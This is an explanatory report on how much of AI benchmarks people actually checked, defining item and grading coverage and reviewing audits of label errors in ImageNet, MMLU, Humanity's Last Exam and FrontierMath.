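# Reporting how much of an AI benchmark humans actually validated

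## What it means to say that people validated a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a shared set of questions or tasks for testing AI models, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to follow progress, and regulators have begun to rely on them. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. They also reviewed roughly 100 critical studies and found a recurring complaint that it is often hard to trace who made a benchmark's data, when, and how.

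Benchmark makers often respond to doubts about a test by saying that experts checked it. Experts can check the questions, the scoring of answers, or both, and a team can check one thoroughly and the other hardly at all.

### From question to score

An item is a single question or task, with any image or file it needs. Each item has an answer key, which is the reference answer, label or set of software tests that determines which responses are correct. A grader marks the model's response by comparing it with the key. The grader may be a program that looks for an exact match, a test suite that runs the model's code, another language model, or a person. A graded response is one model's response to one item, together with its mark. The model's score is usually its average mark.

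The question "At what temperature does water boil?" with the key "100" is faulty because it gives neither a unit nor a pressure. A model that answers 212 degrees Fahrenheit is right but gets no credit. If the writer fixes the wording, the key may still be wrong because somebody typed 110. Both faults are label errors, a term that covers wrong keys and items so ambiguous that no single key is right. Even when the question and the key are sound, a program that looks for the exact string "100" will reject "100 °C". This is a grading error, which people can't find by rereading the item.

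*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes a set of 192 questions, mostly on Mexican financial regulation. The answer key for one question gave a tax amount that the law had since changed, so four models were marked wrong for giving the current amount. AI agents reviewed the 16 questions that the first two models tested had both failed, and found that the test was at fault in every case. In 13 of the 16, the text supplied to the models did not contain the answer.

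Accurate grading does not correct errors in a benchmark's answer key. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade answers to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. They instructed it not to attempt the problem or argue for any answer other than the key. This keeps the grading consistent, but even a model that grades perfectly by the key will pass on every mistake in it. A person who only checks whether the grade matches the key will pass on the same mistakes.

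### Two fractions

Two figures describe how much people checked:

Item coverage = items that a qualified person checked ÷ all items in the benchmark

Grading coverage = graded responses whose marks a qualified person checked ÷ all graded responses behind the published scores

A qualified person here means someone with demonstrated competence in the item's subject. Item coverage is the number of scored items that a qualified person checked, divided by the number of all scored items. Each item counts once, however many people checked it, and items checked only by a script or a model don't count as checked. Candidates discarded during construction are left out of both numbers. Papers often report a pass rate, which is easy to mistake for coverage. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very long documents, language models drafted 3,550 candidates, and 2,104 of them (59.3%) passed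 expert verification. The makers then dropped the easier ones and released 1,519. Item coverage is 100% because experts had passed every released item, while the 59.3% pass rate describes the quality of the drafts.

The unit of grading coverage is the mark given to one model on one item. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, three human annotators labelled the same 1,000 of 21,600 responses. These count as 1,000 checked responses, not 3,000, so the grading coverage is 4.6%.

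The two figures diverge because people check an item once, while every new model produces a new set of responses. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items and experts checked them all. Ten models then take the test, producing 20,000 graded responses, and experts check 400 of the grades. Item coverage is 100% and grading coverage is 2%. If forty more models take the test and experts check nothing more, grading coverage falls to 0.4% of 100,000 responses, while item coverage stays at 100%. (Item coverage can also become outdated, as the Mexican tax figure shows, but more slowly.) *BenchBench* (2026), which measures how well models write benchmarks, is a real example of the gap, with 170,580 graded responses to 16,669 generated items, or about ten for each item.

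Low grading coverage can be adequate. If the 400 marks were a random sample, they would estimate the error rate among 100,000 marks about as well as among 20,000. But the sample contains no answers from the forty later models, which may phrase things in ways that cause the grader to make mistakes. One solution is to draw a new sample for each model. In *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, experts checked a random 20% of the judge's outputs for every model, separately from the earlier expert check of the items.

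### Written, reviewed, verified

"Expert-written", "expert-reviewed" and "human-verified" are different claims, not degrees of the same assurance. "Expert-written" describes who drafted the item, and an expert working alone can mistype the answer key. "Expert-reviewed" means that another competent person looked at the item. Only "human-verified" implies that somebody established that the key is right.

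*Humanity's Last Exam* shows that a question can pass expert review without the reviewer solving it. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews, and organizers or trained reviewers approved it in a second round. The effort was large, but according to the reviewers' instructions, a review took three to five minutes on average. Reviewers were asked to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, but they didn't have to verify it if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues published these instructions in full, and after release they offered rewards for error reports and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions completely. A reader who saw only the words "expert review" would probably have imagined something closer to that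 last step for every question. A later project, *HLE-Verified* (2026), sent the questions back to domain experts and admitted only those whose wording and final answer the experts judged sound.

A claim that people "verified" a benchmark needs to say what they verified. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), people verified the reference answer of every generated item, with a language model's help but making the final decision themselves. Two reviewers also checked whether items required the ability they were supposed to test, but only for 50 items per benchmark. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests understanding of industrial machines, has a grading record for 67 items at its two easier levels. Twenty of those also had a blind re-check, in which the checker works without seeing the stored answer, and 19 came out the same. A coverage figure is hard to interpret without the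 depth of the check, meaning what the checker did, from reading an item to solving it blind.

### The unchecked subject

An overall percentage can also hide subjects that nobody checked. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items, of which 1,500 are mathematics, 300 law and 200 medicine, and a team of mathematicians checks only the mathematics. Item coverage is 75% overall, but it is zero for a hospital choosing between models on the medical score. This can happen without any intent to mislead, since teams tend to check what they know, and there is no reason to expect the unchecked subjects to be equally sound. When Phan and colleagues ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disputed about 18% of the answer keys, compared with their estimate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

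Makers should therefore publish both fractions, as raw counts, for each subject or category, and state who did the checking and what they did. This proposal sets no minimum for either fraction. Hu and colleagues already come close to following it, though their coverage is zero. They reserve a "verified" flag for human experts and leave it false on all 192 items. They also report that a planned review by a former regulator never took place, and ask others not to describe the benchmark as verified.

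Some recent papers give enough detail to work out at least the overall figures. Two examples are *UniCode* (2025), a set of programming problems on which experts spent 10 to 20 minutes each, and *Tampered ML* (2026), in which validators compared research designs without knowing which one had been tampered with.

| Benchmark | What people checked | Share | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *XL-DocBench* | 1,519 of 1,519 items | 100% | 194 experts |
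| *UniCode* | 113 of about 490 items | 23% | 5 senior competitive programmers and algorithm engineers |
| *Tampered ML* | 210 of 1,858 items | 11% | 83 validators from an annotation vendor, 9 expert contractors |
| *BenchBench* | 150 of 16,669 items | 0.9% | 2 raters |
| Hu and colleagues | 0 of 192 items | 0% | nobody yet |
| *SciIntBench* | 1,000 of 21,600 graded responses | 4.6% | 3 annotators |

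The last column affects how to read the others. In *Tampered ML*, the vendor's validators checked 100 items and the expert contractors checked 110, so if only the contractors count as qualified, item coverage falls from 11% to 6%.

### Present practice

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, up to 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. A small language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522, excluded 77, and coded the rest using a fixed questionnaire about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from it. A second reviewer independently coded a random 46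 papers. The pairs of reviewers gave the same answer 68% of the time on average, or 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Their main concern was construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. About half the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of it, but that figure is uncertain because paired reviewers agreed on this question only 54% of the time. It also doesn't measure whether the answer keys are right, since a well-designed test of reasoning can have wrong keys. Correct keys don't establish construct validity either, because a set of sums with no errors would still be a poor test of reasoning in general.

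Of the papers, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 13.0% used human ratings for at least part of the scoring. Neither practice is validation in the sense of the two fractions. People who take the test are scored against the same answer key as the models, including any errors in it, and human raters are graders whose own marks may not have been checked. Model judges did at least part of the scoring in 17.1% of the papers. Exact matching did at least part of it in 81.3% and all of it in 40.7%. Scores in that last group depend almost entirely on the key, so item coverage is the figure a reader most needs. Yet 31.2% of the benchmarks included items generated by language models, and only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests alongside their scores.

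Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to verify the quality and relevance of all items, especially in large or automatically generated sets. Their questionnaire had no question about what share of the items or marks people had checked, so the review does not report how many benchmarks follow this advice. The review does suggest that reporting by category would not be a great burden, because about four in five of the benchmarks already had separate scores for subsets of their items.

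The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024, before model judges became common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, a wider group than benchmark papers. Model judges appeared in under 1% of these papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation (43%). Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the judge with people. In healthcare, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used model judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the others involved a median of three.

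Part of the explanation may be a lack of guidance. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, knew of "very little guidance" on how much human oversight to keep when validating a benchmark. But cost and lack of guidance cannot be the whole explanation, because many teams had already paid for human ratings that they could have compared with a model judge's. Of the 433 papers in which Yang and colleagues found both a model judge and human evaluation, 179 reported no comparison between the two. In about three quarters of those 179, the people and the judge had rated at least one of the same qualities.

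## What audits found in widely used benchmarks

When benchmark makers don't report how much they checked, the best evidence comes from later audits of the finished benchmark. Several groups have audited well-known benchmarks and found label error rates ranging from a fraction of a percent in one dataset to more than half the questions in one subject of another. These rates aren't all comparable, because some auditors drew items at random while others examined only items an algorithm had flagged, and they defined errors differently.

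### Ten datasets from before the chatbots

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten image, text and audio datasets used to test classifiers, which are programs that assign each example to one of a fixed set of classes. The best known is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The datasets were too large to check entirely by hand (one holds 50 million sketches), so the researchers used an algorithm called confident learning to choose which examples people should look at.

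Confident learning uses a dataset's labels and, for each example, the class probabilities predicted by a classifier that was not trained on that example. For each class, the method averages the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it, and uses this average as a threshold. A photograph labelled "tiger" counts as a likely cheetah if its predicted probability of being a cheetah reaches the cheetah threshold. Counting examples by label and likely class gives a table that estimates how often each label is applied to each true class. The estimated error rate is the share of examples in the table whose label and true class differ.

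If that rate is 10% in a set of 50,000, the algorithm flags the 5,000 examples with the lowest margin, which is the classifier's probability for the given label minus its highest probability for any other class. A picture labelled "tiger" that the classifier rates 5% tiger and 90% cheetah has a margin of minus 85 points, so it goes near the top of the list. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is reasonable for tigers and cheetahs, but it ignores anything odd about the individual picture. Some of the method's false alarms were unusual pictures, such as an airplane seen from inside the cockpit.

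Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked flagged examples. Five workers independently compared each one with clear examples of both classes and said whether it showed the given label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. It counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with the given label. On average, 51% of the flagged examples that workers checked were errors by this rule, and the ten datasets had an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The rates ranged from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to 10.1% in the 50 million sketches.

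The error rates are "at least" figures because workers checked only examples that the algorithm had flagged. In ImageNet, it flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images, or about 11%. Workers checked all 5,440 and found 2,916 errors, which is 54% of the flagged images and 5.8% of the whole set. Nobody in the study checked the other 44,560 images, and the 5.8% figure counts them all as correct. If 2% of those had wrong labels, the total would rise to about 3,800 errors, or 7.6%. For the sketches, workers checked only a random 2,500 of the 6.8 million flagged, so the number of errors among the flagged sketches also had to be estimated.

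The total also depends on what counts as an error. For 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, a majority of workers chose the algorithm's suggested replacement label. For 597 the majority saw both classes in the picture, for 293 it saw neither, and for 598 there was no majority. Counting only the 1,428 clear replacements would have given ImageNet an error rate of 2.9%, half the published rate.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting or removing the label errors in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a set of small images, did not change how models ranked. But the ranking was fragile, because larger models reproduced the systematic labelling mistakes more faithfully than smaller ones. On the mislabelled images, the larger models therefore scored higher by the original labels and lower by the corrected ones. If mislabelled images had made up about another 6% of the ImageNet test, a small model called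 ResNet-18 would have outscored the larger ResNet-50 by the corrected labels.

### When label errors change a ranking

A little algebra shows why the ranking can survive so many errors. Let *e* be the share of items with label errors, *a* a model's accuracy on the sound items, and *m* how often the model happens to give the keyed answer on the faulty ones. Then

Measured score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

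If no model ever matches a faulty key, *m* is zero for all of them. Every score then falls by the same proportion and the ranking doesn't change, though even a perfect model can score no higher than 1 − *e*. A weaker model can overtake a stronger one only if it matches faulty keys more often, and by enough to make up for its lower score on the items with correct keys.

Suppose that two models get 80% and 78% of the correctly labeled items right. If 5% of the benchmark's items are mislabeled, the better model's lead on the rest is worth 1.9 points instead of 2, and the weaker model ties only if it matches the wrong labels 38 percentage points more often. If 20% are mislabeled, it needs to match them only 8 points more often. A modest error rate can therefore seriously affect the ranking of models that are close together, though it usually does little to the ranking of models that are far apart.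 It affects absolute scores in both cases.

### MMLU, subject by subject

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) audited MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Fourteen annotators re-examined 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, for a total of 5,700 of the 14,042 questions (41%). Because the questions were chosen at random, and not because someone had flagged them, the results also give information about the questions that nobody re-examined.

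The annotators first judged whether the question and its four options were clear. Then they searched for the original source, or for evidence from textbooks and official bodies, and decided whether exactly one option was right and whether it matched the answer key. They could also mark a question as needing more expertise. The 14 annotators, whom Gema and colleagues call experts, were the paper's own authors. They almost certainly lacked demonstrated competence in some of the 57 subjects, so 41% is a generous figure for item coverage.

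"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have errors. The estimate weights each subject by its size, because the sample took 100 questions from each subject, which is all of abstract algebra but only 7% of professional law. The unweighted error rate is 5.9%.

| Subject | Questions in MMLU | Errors per 100 checked | Of these, wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | 33 |
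| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | 3 |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | 21 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | 2 |
| Business ethics | 100 | 14 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 311 | 0 | 0 |

Professional law contributes about 30% of the estimated 910 or so errors in MMLU. Virology is the best-known case, but it is a small subject and contributes only about a tenth. Law is therefore the better place to start repairing the overall MMLU score, though someone who cares about medicine would do better to start with virology.

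In nine subjects, the annotators found no errors in the 100 questions they checked. Those 100 were all the questions in medical genetics and high school computer science. In philosophy they were only a third, so the subject as a whole could still have an error rate of about 2%.

Only 1.42% of the questions had a clearly wrong answer key. More were unclear (2.47%) or had more than one right option (1.54%), and the remaining faulty questions had unclear options or no right option. Many of the faults look like copying errors. Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and part of the question became option A while option D was lost. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. The law questions assume American law without saying so, an omission that a reader from elsewhere would call an error but an American law student might not notice.

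Checkers differ on judgements like that last one. Three annotators independently labelled five of the worst subjects. Their agreement on whether a question had any error was perfect for formal logic (1.0 on a scale where 0 is chance) but much lower for virology (0.67) and human sexuality (0.64). The 57% figure for virology is therefore less certain than it looks, but the subject is unreliable even allowing for this disagreement.

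Gema and colleagues also compared ten leading models of the time on five subjects with many errors, first on all the questions and then on only the sound ones. In virology, the models' scores rose from 55–60% to 86–93%, so the faulty questions had made them appear to know far less than they did. By the formula above, a model that scored 60% overall and 91% on the sound questions must have given the keyed answer on more than a third of the faulty ones, so *m* is well above zero in a multiple-choice test.

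The evidence on rankings is weaker than the paper suggests. Its main example is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which rose from 16th place to first in virology when the faulty questions were removed. But only three percentage points separated those places on the full set of questions. On the 43 questions that remained, Llama answered 40 correctly and the models in fifth place answered 39.

In a second example, GPT-4 fell to tenth in human sexuality when its score dropped from 91% on all the questions to 43% on the sound ones. The two scores can't come from the same set of responses, because 91% on the subject's 131 questions leaves about 12 wrong answers, while 43% on the 83 sound questions in the sample requires 47. Label errors therefore can't explain the drop, and a fault in reading the model's answers seems likelier.

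In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. The paper suggests they may have memorized the test during training. That may be right, but most of the faulty questions in those two subjects (11 of 18 in law, 9 of 13 in logic) had more than one correct option. A model can reason its way to the option marked correct in the answer key on such a question without having seen it before.

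These label errors matter more as scores rise. By the time the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. A model that scores 92% fails 8% of the questions, and label errors could account for most of those failures. The paper introduced a benchmark meant to give models more room to improve.

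### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

Expert reviewers often spent only a few minutes on each question in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE). Before any reviewer saw a question, Phan and colleagues tested it on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. People made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

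The filter makes sense for building a hard test, but it also raises the share of wrong answer keys. It discards a sound question when a model answers it correctly. If the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure, so the filter keeps the question as if it were very hard.

Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% have wrong answer keys, leaving 950 sound questions and 50 bad ones. The models solve 80% of the sound questions, so the filter removes 760 and keeps 190. The models never match a wrong key, so the filter keeps all 50 bad questions. Of the 240 questions left, 50 have wrong keys, or about 21%. The filter has made the error rate about four times higher without adding any new errors.

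With *w* for the share of submissions with wrong keys and *s* for the share of sound questions that models solve, the general rule is

Share of survivors with wrong keys = *w* ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *s*))

The result depends heavily on how good the filtering models are. If they solve half of the sound questions, 9.5% of the remaining questions have wrong answer keys, and if they solve 95%, 51% do. A benchmark maker who repeats the procedure every year with the newest models will therefore get a higher share of wrong keys each time, even if contributors are just as careful as before.

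The example assumes that models never match a wrong key, and it leaves out human review. Models do sometimes match a wrong key, because they share a popular misconception with the question's author or because they guess. If they match a fifth of the 50, the share of wrong keys among the remaining questions falls from 21% to 17%. If reviewers instead catch half of the 50 and discard no sound questions, the share falls from 21% to about 12%. Reviewing these questions is harder than reviewing the raw submissions, because the key and several strong models disagree on all of them. For the same reason, the same amount of time spent checking finds more errors after the filter than before it.

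HLE later went through another similar selection. According to Scale AI, the makers used models with web search to find questions that might be easy to look up. They audited these by hand, removed those whose answers were easy to find online, and replaced some from a backup pool. This helps prevent HLE from merely testing the ability to search. But a correct answer is more likely than a wrong one to be on the web, so the makers probably removed more sound questions than faulty ones.

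Like HLE, the hard subset of CritPt v2 used by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, leaves out questions that models could already answer. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts, which left 40. If two of the 70 had wrong answer keys that the models never matched, both would be among the 40, and the error rate would rise from 2.9% to 5%. The CritPt team had revised the questions, which should help, but any mistake they missed now affects a larger share of the score.

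### What people found in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI agents for science, published an audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions from HLE. It used its own literature-search agent and human experts, and reported that published research contradicted 29% of the answers. A contradicting paper is strong evidence that an answer is wrong, but not proof, because the paper may be mistaken or may concern slightly different conditions. An answer may also be wrong even if no published paper contradicts it.

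Phan and colleagues give lower estimates, 15.4% for the whole public set and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 15.4% figure comes from the students' full solutions. The students solved a sample of 200 questions, the makers removed or revised questions with similar faults, and the students then solved a new sample of 200. The margin of error for a sample of 200 is about 5 points either way.

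The second figure, which covers the fields FutureHouse examined, becomes 25% if one reviewer's dissent is enough to count an answer key as disputed. That is close to FutureHouse's 29%, so much of the apparent dispute between the makers and their critics may be about how many experts have to object. A single dissenter may be wrong, particularly on questions this hard, but requiring several objections will miss errors that only one reviewer had the background to see.

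In February 2026, a team from Alibaba, including its Qwen model group, released *HLE-Verified*, the most extensive recheck, which covers all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

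| Check | Questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Literature contradicted 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, whole public set | A final sample of 200 | Experts disagreed with 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues, separate review | A subset in biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with about 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| *HLE-Verified* | All 2,500 | 668 kept, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

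In the last row, only 27% of HLE questions passed unchanged, but that doesn't mean the other 73% are wrong. The team put a question in the first group only if it had positive evidence that the question was sound, and sent anything doubtful onward. Many of the revised questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring.

The published scores allow a better estimate of how many questions had faults that affect scoring. The team tested models on the old and new versions of the text-only questions and reported separate scores for those whose wording or answer had changed. If scores moved only on the changed questions, their share of the set is the overall gain divided by the gain on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, which implies a share of 26%. The results for the other six models imply between 24% and 29%. So the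 experts changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of those edits only repaired notation, but the 689 questions that nobody resolved may contain further errors.

Some of the wrong answers came from real confusion about the subject. One question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked what share of the proposals the target accepts when the two models are the same. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences between the two runs. The revisers changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. Their answer is better for a question about the algorithm, but the original is an understandable answer for an engineer to give.

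#### Results by subject

The subject breakdown in *HLE-Verified* covers only the 1,832 questions that did not pass the first stage, so its percentages are not error rates for HLE as a whole. Of these questions, the experts judged 36.8% of the mathematics answers and 38.2% of the biology and medicine answers wrong. They judged 59.6% and 58.6% right, respectively, and could not decide on the rest.

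In physics, engineering and the humanities, by contrast, the experts confirmed fewer than 30% of the answers and left between two thirds and three quarters as uncertain. The team limited its repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought independent experts could settle what was correct, and put questions with less clear standards in the uncertain group. The low share of confirmed answers therefore doesn't mean that the answer keys in those subjects are worse. But the label "verified" on the whole collection is of little use to a philosopher or an engineer, because most of the doubtful questions in their fields remain unresolved.

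The questions that the team repaired had different faults in different fields. In biology and medicine, 97.2% of the defective answers were simply incorrect. In computer science, 94.6% of the defects in question wording were errors of notation or formatting. A computer scientist could probably fix several of those in an hour, but correcting a biology answer takes someone who knows the right answer.

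#### Effects on scores

After the corrections, all seven models gained between about 8 and 12 points on the full text-only set. Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, rising from 40.4% to 48.2%, and the ranking stayed the same except for a broken tie for fourth place. The gaps between models did change, with the lead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.2 shrinking from 5.6 points to 3.5.

The models' ranking shifted more on the questions with changed wording or answers. GPT-5.2 rose from third on the original versions to first on the corrected ones, with 52.5%. The models had scored only 8% to 20% on the original versions, so they matched the answer key on a few of the faulty questions. The filter example's assumption that models never match a wrong key is therefore only slightly too strong.

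The repair process may have inflated these gains somewhat. A model that proposed corrections had access to earlier models' responses to the same question, and the experts who made the final choice also saw the models' answers. Where experts were unsure, a revised key could drift towards the answers models tend to give. But there is no sign that the team favoured its own model, Qwen3-Max, which gained 8.2 points, near the bottom of the range.

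Label errors had distorted calibration scores as well as accuracy. HLE's graders ask each model how confident it is and compute a calibration error, which is high when confidence and correctness don't match. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. A model that is confident in a right answer will look overconfident if the key is wrong, so people who used the original HLE to study overconfidence were partly measuring errors in the answer key.

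### HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued their own smaller version, HLE-Diamond. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original with it in its index of model ability. Artificial Analysis's announcement calls HLE-Diamond a "refined" set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. It does not state how many questions a person checked, who checked them, or whether the checkers solved the questions or only read them. "Refined" could mean anything from having people solve every question again without seeing the answers to removing questions that someone had complained about.

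Model scores put some limits on how many answer keys could be wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68% overall, scoring 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions. If a model never matches a wrong key, every wrong key counts as a failure, so at most 22% of the reasoning keys and 42% of the knowledge keys could be wrong. These limits are far too loose to be reassuring, and they assume that the answers were marked correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a language model decides whether each answer is equivalent to the key.

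OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 78% on reasoning but only 50% on knowledge. Artificial Analysis concludes that knowledge questions are harder for the leading models. This may be right, since a model without search tools can't work out an obscure fact it never learned. But wrong answer keys would produce the same gap if they were more common among the knowledge questions. Reporting how many answers people checked in each half, and how many they found to be wrong, would help distinguish the two explanations.

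## Deciding what counts as a check

One reviewer might read an HLE-Diamond question for a minute, while another spends a day solving it. Both can truthfully say they checked it, but they will find different errors.

### Five depths

Suppose an item asks how many diagonals a 20-sided polygon has. The author counts every pair of corners as a diagonal, works out 20 × 19 ÷ 2, and enters 190 as the key. But 20 of those pairs are neighbouring corners joined by a side, so the right answer is 170.

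The quickest check is to read the item for clarity, which takes a minute or two for a short question. This catches missing units or images, garbled text and undefined terms. It can't catch the wrong answer key here, because the question is clear.

A checker who also reads the key and its explanation will notice a typing error, such as a key of 710 when the explanation arrives at 170, and may notice a gap in the argument. But following an argument is much easier than finding the flaw in it. A checker in a hurry will accept "every pair of corners gives a diagonal", even though neighbouring corners give a side. The reviews in *Humanity's Last Exam* took three to five minutes a question, and most were no deeper than this kind of check.

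Confirming the answer means looking it up or redoing the calculation. Looking it up catches false and outdated facts, and anyone who looked up the formula for diagonals would see that 190 is wrong. Recalculating 20 × 19 ÷ 2 would not help, because the arithmetic is correct but the author chose the wrong calculation. Looking up the answer also fails when the checker uses the same faulty textbook as the author. Confirming an answer can take from a few minutes for a date to hours for a hard-to-find result in specialist literature.

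Solving the item without seeing the key (a blind solution) removes the author's influence. A competent solver gets 170, and the mismatch with the key exposes the error. This catches wrong keys from almost any cause, unless the solver makes the same mistake as the author. It is worse at catching bad wording, because a solver who guesses what the author meant will reach the keyed answer and may not mention the problem. The check requires someone who can solve the item, and it takes as long as solving it.

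When a solver's answer doesn't match the key, either could be wrong. In the most thorough check, two or more people solve the item separately, then compare their work with the key and settle any disagreement. This catches the solvers' mistakes and reveals ambiguities that each solver had resolved alone. It can still miss a misconception that the whole field shares. It takes at least twice as much work as one blind solution, plus time for discussion, which is longest for the worst items.

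A deeper check doesn't necessarily include the shallower ones. For example, if people have solved a benchmark's items but never read them critically, the answer keys may be correct while the items are poorly worded.

### FrontierMath's first review

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem would take a specialist hours or days. A program checks the answers, which are numbers or other mathematical objects. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* (November 2024), when more than 60 mathematicians had contributed.

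Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Second reviewers then checked a random subsample and found errors that needed correction in about 1 in 20 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this to the error rate in ImageNet and promised more expert review and larger rewards for error reports.

The announcement doesn't give the size of the subsample. It was 35 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, a wiki article that summarizes the technical report. The second reviewers found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. "About 1 in 20" therefore seems to count only the two wrong answers, which are 5.7% of 35.

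The same article describes the first round as "blind peer review". This presumably means that reviewers didn't know who wrote each problem, which is different from solving it without seeing the solution. Authors submitted a detailed solution with each problem, so a reviewer could follow the author's argument without having to work out their own.

### The 2026 audit

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. It released the second version on June 12 and listed the changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to early research problems, and Tier 4 is the hardest set.

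| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these "small but critical errors". *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary by abvx, describes a large share of them as lost signs, off-by-one counts, and correct ideas that authors had implemented wrongly in the checking code. Epoch's changelog gives the number of corrections and removals, but not how many of the other 203 problems a person re-examined, or how closely. It is therefore unclear how much of the benchmark the audit covered, and the 42% figure may be too low.

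### Sample size or depth?

The gap between 5% and 42% has several possible causes, but bad luck in a small sample doesn't explain it. Two errors in 35 problems give a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 19%. A reader who knew the sample size in 2024 would have known that the true rate could be more than three times the published one, but 42% is far outside the interval. If 42% of the problems had contained errors that the second reviewers could recognize and would count, the chance of finding two or fewer in 35 would have been about two in a million.

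The benchmark's growth is another possible cause. The technical report analysed an early version with 119 problems, so the random sample didn't include problems that Epoch added later. But if only 6% of those 119 were faulty, about two thirds of the later additions to Tiers 1–3 must have been faulty to bring the number of faulty problems to 128. That seems unlikely, because the fault rate in Tier 4, which was all written later, was 38%.

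The definition of an error matters much more. The table below assumes that no problem in the sample had two faults.

| What counts as an error | Problems out of 35 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2 | 6% | 0.7–19% |
| Wrong answers and missing assumptions | 8 | 23% | 10–40% |
| Those and guessable problems | 10 | 29% | 15–46% |

By the broader definitions, the second reviewers' findings come close to the audit's result. The reviewers may have seen many of the problems, and the headline figure may have left them out. Epoch's own definition was in between. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7% and counts fatal ambiguities as well as faults in the key or the checking script. So Epoch apparently judged most of the missing assumptions not to be fatal.

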